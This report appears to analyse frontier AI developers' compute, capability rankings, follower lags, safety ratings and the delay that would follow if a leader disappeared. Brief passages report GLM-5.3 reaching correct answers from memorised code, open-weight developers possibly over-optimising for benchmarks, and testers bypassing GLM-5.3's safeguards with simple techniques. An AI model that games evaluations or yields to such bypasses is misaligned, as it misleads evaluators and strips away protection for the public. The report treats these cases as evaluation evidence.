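The spending method starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of 2025 and divides by the going price of a chip-hour, which gives 1.64 million H100e (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million). The power method's result differs by only 6%. But for the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000, a gap of about a third, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

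Neither method counts the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Counting them might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, but OpenAI can't move them to research, which is a good reason to leave them out when estimating its chance of being first. Epoch AI does count the compute used when cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue. That compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

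### Anthropic, from dollars to chips

Anthropic has published no power figures. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had only press reports of its cloud bills, which were $2.5 billion for that year and $6.8 billion for 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it was running at about $4 billion a year when 2024 ended. Epoch AI allows for growth that came later in 2025 and settles on $3.58 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, with 8,760 hours in a year, the sum is

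$$\frac{\$3.58 \text{ billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}600 \text{ H100e}$$

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 209,000, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the whole year's $2.5 billion bill by the same price gives only 146,000, because the bill reflects average capacity over the year and the fleet was growing fast. Price matters about as much, since the estimate would be 272,000 at $1.50 an hour and 163,000 at $2.50.

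The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo from OpenAI to its own investors, which gave a figure of 1.4 GW. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and adjusts for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet and provide less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. On this basis, it estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e.

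Other evidence supports a figure of that size. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips. Each is equivalent to about 0.66 H100e, so these alone would provide about 660,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and Google's TPU chips.

The cloud bills are harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic's reported bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote the memo for people who had invested in its lead, so any bias probably understated Anthropic's power, and correcting for it would widen the gap between the two ratios. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or that the two figures may count different things.

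### Testing the estimates against Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's own accounts allow a partial test. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, became public on 26 October 2026 with a cover note that it was incomplete and might change. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results and most of the missing totals, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Another on 10 November set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Trading had not yet begun.

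Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Earlier press reports had put its planned spending for the second quarter at about $6 billion. It actually spent $5.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, so the leaked figure was about 7% too high.

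These figures also help with the conflict over 2025. If the reported $6.8 billion for that year is right and covers the same costs, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much as in the first. It then spent about $3.35 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which implies a rate of roughly $12 billion a year at the turn of the year. A smooth curve through OpenAI's two annual bills puts its rate at about $24 billion, so using year-end rates raises the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's from 42% to about half. Epoch AI's estimates imply a ratio of 68% in H100e. The rest of the gap would close if Anthropic paid a little over a quarter less than OpenAI per unit of compute, which is plausible because it relies on Amazon's and Google's own chips. The bills and the memo could therefore both be roughly right.

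Converting the newer figures into chips is less reliable because prices have changed. The second quarter's $5.6 billion would rent an average of 1.3 million H100e at $1.95 an hour each, or 2.2 million at the $1.15 that the reconciliation implies. Some recent deals cost far more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for chips that Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 an hour per H100e.

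Third-quarter spending is even harder to convert into an estimate of compute. Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. Such capacity usually costs more per unit, so spending can rise much more than the number of chips.

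Ranking developers by net loss would make Anthropic, one of the best-funded, look like one of the most financially troubled. Its prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company's own value had risen. The operating loss, which leaves out that charge, was $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

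The same caution applies to the $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment, with many payments due as late as 2045. Earlier press estimates ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that they cover different periods and mix fixed obligations with possible spending. Some contracts are easy to leave. For example, either side can end a SpaceX deal worth up to $120.5 billion with 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027.

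The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is the useful figure for estimating Anthropic's compute next year. It is about three times the annual rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic could still buy more at short notice.

Second-hand accounts of a filing also need checking. UA.News reports that Anthropic had $417 billion of compute agreements on 31 December 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, gives minimum purchase commitments of about $55 billion on that date, excluding leases, and $265.6 billion six months later. Several of the largest contracts began in April 2026 or later, so the December date is probably a mistake. An analyst who relied on it would place Anthropic's expansion at least several months too early.

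### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and neither company publishes the division.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assigns 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half to DeepMind:

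$$3.42 \text{ million} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.57 \text{ million H100e}$$

The full simulation gives 1.58 million. Both percentages are largely guesses, with intervals of 20% to 61% and 40% to 81%, and they account for most of the width of the final range. The available clues conflict somewhat. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. Since Google Cloud takes another half, that would leave 10% for advertising, search, maps and every consumer use of Gemini. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.76 billion of costs in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research. This is nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google's chips are cheaper, so DeepMind could easily have had as much research compute as OpenAI.

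Meta similarly divided its running compute, about 1.7 million H100e, between Meta Superintelligence Labs and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52%, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and calls the estimate rough.

In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this hardly narrows the range for the core business's share of AI spending. Suppose 70% of capital spending was on AI and 51% went to the core business. If the core business received all of the 30% not spent on AI, its AI systems would have received only 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending. Their share could also have been much higher.

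SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has disclosed its chip counts. Its two main sites had at least 554,000 H100e, and other sites and rentals added about 61,000. The total of 615,000 is the median that Epoch AI published when it launched the data. The figure on the methodology page is 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the next group of chips was already running.

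| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 4.0 times |
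| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 | 3.1 times |

Although OpenAI has the higher median, there is nearly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more, if the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. An analyst should carry that uncertainty into the final ranking and not simply record OpenAI as first.

How old the figures are can matter more than how wide their intervals are. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it triples in less than ten months, so by late 2026 the table understates the compute of all five developers, by different amounts. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. SpaceX has leased part of its fleet to Anthropic, so Anthropic now uses some chips that SpaceX owns.

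Growth at this pace can't continue for long unless the world makes chips faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, one developer could expand quickly only by taking capacity from others or by getting more chips made. A regulator that controlled the supply of chips would then have more power over how fast each developer grows than it would now.

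### Research compute and final training runs

Compute that serves customers earns money but does little to produce the next capability. For estimating who will be first, research compute is the better measure. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate Anthropic's division:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
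| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two-thirds. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, leaving about 900,000 H100e for research at the end of the year. If Anthropic's research share was then between half and two-thirds, it had roughly 600,000 to 800,000 H100e for research. Anthropic may therefore have been closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute, if both companies divided their chips roughly as they divided their spending.

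The division can also change within a day. Albergotti reported that most of the Trainium2 chips in Amazon's Project Rainier data centres ran Claude for users, while Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused when demand rose in the morning. This is consistent with the accounts, which also cover Anthropic's other chips and count internal use as research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more than it can supply. A developer in that position can speed up its research without buying more chips if it accepts less revenue.

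Even within research, most compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare a developer's total spending on research compute with the cost of the final run for each model it released. They estimate the cost of a run from a chip's useful speed and hourly rent, as the previous section did for a run of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI spent about $500 million out of $5 billion on final runs in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

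Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, made similar comparisons possible when they published prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
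| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Ranking developers by their final training runs would put MiniMax ahead of Z.ai, although Z.ai spent 50% more on research compute. It would also make OpenAI look about 15 times as large as MiniMax, although OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute. The thresholds in the previous section measure final runs or something close to them, so they are also poor measures of the size of a research programme.

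MiniMax's position in that comparison is uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of its estimated final-run costs, and Denain and Wu could only place that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because research spending still includes work on them. These are also shares of spending, and final runs take a larger share of operations because chips sit idle less often during them than during experiments.

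A list based on final training runs can also miss failures and unused capacity. By late 2024, Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips for training frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 chips to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

### Chinese developers

The two Hong Kong prospectuses give rare company-reported figures for Chinese research budgets. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, MiniMax's research bill would have paid for 5,000 to 11,000 H100e throughout the year, and Z.ai's for 8,000 to 16,000. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 was more than 50 times either estimate. Z.ai's true total is somewhat higher, because its figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, not any hardware it owns.

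These companies are small, so they are a poor guide to China's largest developers. Alibaba, for example, owns a cloud business, so even if outsiders knew how many chips it had, they would face the same problem as with Google. Chip sales are also less certain. Epoch AI takes its figures for Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, from third-party estimates, and it isn't clear whether they refer to chips sold or chips in use. An analyst should therefore give the larger Chinese developers their own wide intervals rather than leave their cells blank, which readers may read as zero.

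### What budgets cannot show

Developers differ in what they get from their compute, so it would be naive to divide the chance of being first among the five American developers in proportion to their compute. That would give OpenAI 28%, DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. Epoch AI warns that the five with the most compute are not necessarily the leaders in model quality, and in May 2026 it judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in programming tasks that a model carries out by itself. A developer that learns from others' results can also skip many experiments of the kind that made up most of OpenAI's research spending.

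A developer's budget is also a poor guide to how much an outside funder could influence it. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in six months, or about $33 million a day. The funder's $5 million in the first section's example would pay for less than four hours of that spending. Outside money on that scale can't noticeably change how much research a frontier developer does. It can still matter if it changes a decision, such as which tests a model must pass before release, but the accounts don't show how open the company is to such changes.

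The accounts also don't separate research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer. Anthropic reports its costs as cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, so safety experiments and capability experiments fall under the same heading. Two developers with identical research budgets could differ tenfold in safety spending, and a comparison of their compute would not show the difference.

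## Measuring who leads and how quickly others could take a leader's place

Evaluators can estimate a developer's lead from its compute, but they have to test its models to measure that lead. Test results also show how long rivals took to match earlier leaders, which is the best evidence of how soon another developer would replace a leader that disappeared.

### How evaluators compare models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as the share of mathematics problems that a model solves. Each benchmark separates models well only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Under its deliberately simple assumptions, a score of 50% fixes a model's place on Epoch AI's capability scale to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of 4 points. The strongest models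 reach 95% first, so a single benchmark tends to be least precise for the leading models.

Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks and can therefore compare models that never took the same tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

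$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level better, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

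The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR. If that relationship still holds, a model 8 points behind the leader can complete tasks about a third as long.

Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The new method draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the observed scores. An AI model's ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The method does not assume that newer models or those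 trained with more compute are better, so an analyst can use the index alongside compute estimates without counting the same evidence twice.

### The latest standings

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026. By 17 November, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places. Two other rankings order the models differently. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* covers the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, covers Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models.

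| Ranking | Date (2026) | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 |
| ECI | 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places | |
| Artificial Analysis | November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
| Arena, overall | 9–15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1526 ± 10 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1522 ± 5 |
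| Arena, web design and front-end code | 9–15 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1838 ± 21 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 1815 ± 12 |

OpenAI had one of the top two models on the ECI in November but none in Arena's overall top ten, where Meta had two. The rankings differ partly because Arena's voters favor answers they like, while the ECI is based on correct answers. Developers also have different strengths. In September GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

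Many of the gaps are smaller than their uncertainty. In Epoch AI's summer 2026 scores, the 90% intervals of the top models extended about 3 points to either side. If errors of that size are independent, a model with a 2-point lead has a nearly 80% chance of being ahead. Scores also change between editions as new results come in. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, which would have put Google in the lead in February. In a later edition, they scored 154.6 and 156.2, which put OpenAI in the lead for February instead.

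GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has since changed 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks. That count overstates the turnover among developers because it includes developers overtaking their own models. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI did this in 8 of the 17 changes and held the lead for about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. Each time Anthropic or Google took the lead during that period, OpenAI regained it within three months.

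### What public scores hide

The strongest model in a dangerous domain may not appear in a public ranking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, but gave access only to selected defenders. Epoch AI's list of models that have led the ECI omits it, going from GPT-5.4 Pro in March to GPT-5.5 Pro in late April. OpenAI likewise gives only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. If leaders hold back their best models for longer than followers do, comparisons based on release dates understate the lead.

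Even evaluators with early access may not be able to properly test the version customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Results also depend on the test conditions. A model usually does better if it can spend longer reasoning, and Epoch AI's data on Claude Opus 4.6 include runs with no extended reasoning and runs with budgets of up to 120,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces the resulting bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent ones.

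High scores can also come from familiarity with the answers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, asked Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code reconstructed from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily raise GLM-5.3's score relative to theirs. But Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the true gap between open and closed models larger than the measured one.

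A single index can also hide an uneven profile. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates scientific knowledge, the ability to carry out tasks independently, fluid intelligence and older question-and-answer tests. In its results, models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, so a ranking for biological or cyber risk needs tests specific to that field. A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In November, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own staff to six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

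### How far behind the followers are

Between September 2024 and April 2026, OpenAI released ten models that topped the ECI when released. By Epoch AI's scores, another developer matched them after a median of three and a half months, ranging from six weeks to seven months. The seven-month lag shows how much these figures can depend on small differences in score. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06 in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.91 in July. Because Grok 4 fell 0.15 points short, the first model to match o3 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. If that difference were treated as a tie, the lag would be under three months.

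Open-weight developers are a little further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the ECI gap. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

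Converting points into months is risky because the result depends on the assumed rate of progress. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Progress was faster between December 2025 and April 2026, at about 18 points a year, but at that rate 8 points would still take more than five months. The lag in months is a safer input for estimating a replacement date because it requires no such assumption.

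Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data up to early August 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, with a score of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to exceed that score, came out 4.4 months before Kimi K3. On Arena, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the overall leader, so voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. In front-end work the gap was 151 points, so they would prefer the leader's answer about 70% of the time.

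Most estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities are longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less cyber-capable than the strongest closed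 American models, though probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

Two later estimates cover its successor, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, place it alongside Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restricted release of Mythos Preview was justified. Barry's October 2026 comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a longer lag. GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment, so a lag of at least six months would put it level with closed models from March or earlier. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well.

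### How much followers copy

Denain and Wu describe several ways for a follower to learn from a leader. It can read the leader's papers, pick up rumours, study how the leader's models behave, distil a model from its outputs, or simply learn that something is possible. Since most of a leader's research compute goes on exploration, a follower that knew which experiments to skip could reproduce the results with a fraction of the compute.

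Direct evidence of copying is patchy. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. MiniMax also used a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, which is what we would expect from a developer that skips experiments. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion. They put little weight on Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

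A rough calculation suggests that followers stay closer to the leader than their compute alone would allow. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts America's compute advantage over China at about ten to one and its lead in capability at about seven months. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold disadvantage amounts to about 20 months of growth, so something other than compute must be closing about two-thirds of that gap. Copying and better use of scarce chips are two possible explanations. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's speed comes from copying, so any figure for it is an assumption.

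### If the leader disappeared

Suppose a leader is about to reach a dangerous capability, its closest follower is four months behind, and a quarter of the follower's speed comes from copying the leader. If the leader disappears now, the follower still has four months of work to do, but at three-quarters of its former speed:

$$\frac{4}{0.75} \approx 5.3 \text{ months}$$

The capability therefore first arrives 5.3 months later than it would have. This estimate assumes that the leader disappears at the last moment, that copying stops at once, and that nobody takes over the leader's staff, chips or customers.

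If the leader still needed $T$ months, the follower has $T + 4$ months of work. Let $s$ be its new speed as a fraction of its old one. The delay is then

$$\frac{T + 4}{s} - T$$

If the follower's speed is 0.75, removing the leader a year before it would have succeeded delays the capability by 9.3 months. The delay is shorter if the follower can still learn from what the leader left behind. If the follower keeps its full speed until it reaches the point where the leader stopped, the delays are 4 and 8 months instead of 5.3 and 9.3.

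Transfers of staff and chips can matter more than either of these assumptions:

| Effect of transfers on the follower's own speed | New speed | Delay if the leader goes at the last moment | Delay if it goes a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 5.3 months | 9.3 months |
| Up by a fifth | 0.90 | 4.4 months | 5.8 months |
| Up by half | 1.125 | 3.6 months | 2.2 months |
| Doubled | 1.50 | 2.7 months | −1.3 months |

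In the bottom right cell, the capability arrives sooner without the leader because the enlarged follower has a year to use its extra speed. The follower's research speed seems unlikely to double, though. If OpenAI had taken over all of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown by about two-thirds, and its research would probably have sped up by less than that. Several rivals would also compete for the chips. Still, rivals would very likely get some of them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware and the owners would look for other companies to rent it to. Departing staff would bring unpublished methods with them, which could partly make up for followers no longer having the leader to copy. Many customers could switch easily, and some would save money. At advertised prices, the tasks that both models solved every time cost AISI $15.17 each with Claude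 Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

The delay also depends on which developer takes over. Open-weight developers, with their four-month lag, would take the lead only if every leading closed developer stopped. If OpenAI alone disappeared, its successor would probably be Anthropic or Google. With the median lag of three and a half months, and the successor again losing a quarter of its speed, the delay would be 4.7 months. If all the closed leaders stopped, a cyber capability with a lag of six and a half months would arrive 8.7 months late with the same loss of speed, or 13 months late if open-weight developers owe half their speed to copying.

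These delays can replace the one-year guess in the first section's example, where developer A had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it was first and its successor had a 12% chance. If safety research proceeds at the pace in Gan's illustrative calibration, the successor's risk falls to 10% after a delay of about two months and to about 7.6% after 5.3 months. The 5.3-month delay changes A's counterfactual contribution from -1 to +1.2 percentage points. If transfers cut the delay to 2.2 months, the contribution is almost zero.

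The successor's 12% may be too low if the successor is less careful. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic has a stake in this result because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

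### Are leaders interchangeable?

The record gives some support to the view that leading AI developers are replaceable. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made by rival companies, both appeared in April 2026, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. If either company had not existed, the other would still have made such a jump that month, unless it depended on its rival's work. On this view, an analyst should give little weight to whether any one leader exists and more to rules that bind them all.

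Others reply that a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders for this reason, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That makes the head start valuable, although the vulnerabilities must still be fixed before anyone is protected, and the figure comes from Anthropic's report on its own programme. Transformer makes a similar case for the value of America's seven-month lead over China. Past lags may also be a poor guide to future ones if AI comes to do much of the research, because a leader could then use its lead to pull further ahead.

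Replaceability is hardest to judge when one developer discovers something that changes the whole field. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that kind of reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-mini, the stronger of OpenAI's first two reasoning models on the ECI, a little over four months later. But DeepSeek already knew the approach worked, so those four months don't show how long other developers would have taken to find the idea without OpenAI.

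If nobody else would have found the method for another year, then without it the frontier would have ended the year 8 points lower at those rates, a gap as large as that between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The true loss might have been smaller, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models and might otherwise have improved the older kind faster. Other laboratories may also have been close. Google released its own reasoning model the day after R1, though both came four months after OpenAI's. The time rivals take to match a developer's models is therefore a poor estimate of when they would have made its discoveries themselves. Instead of relying on release dates, an analyst would do better to ask researchers which ideas several laboratories were already pursuing.

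## Judging how a developer's conduct changes the risk

Two developers that reach the same dangerous capability on the same day can pose very different risks. One may guard the model closely, test it before its own staff use it, and sell access only to approved customers. The other may give it to every employee at once and publish the weights a month later. In the first section's example, differences like these could explain why developer B is more likely than A to cause a catastrophe if it is first. An analyst can look at six aspects of conduct:

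| Aspect | What to find out | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Could criminals or a foreign state copy them? | Developers rarely disclose their defences |
| Testing | Did it come before staff used the model, or only before public release? | Developers run and report most tests themselves |
| Release policy | Who gets the model, and with what safeguards? | Policies change from one model to the next |
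| Incident record | What went wrong, and who noticed? | Careful developers may report more |
| Checks on management | Can anyone else stop a release? | Nobody may ever have used the power |
| Costs borne for safety | Has the developer given up time or revenue? | A delay may have technical causes |

Security has become more important as developers have changed their arguments that their models are safe. A developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards make the model safe despite them. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. These companies therefore depend on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. A thief who copied the weights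 could run the model without those filters, and would immediately have the same capabilities as the developer.

Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer has it. The 2026 incidents described below all happened during tests or training.

### How two published ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain,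 then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "may consider" lowers them. The criteria have different weights, but the four groups they fall into (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance) count equally.

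| Developer | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% |

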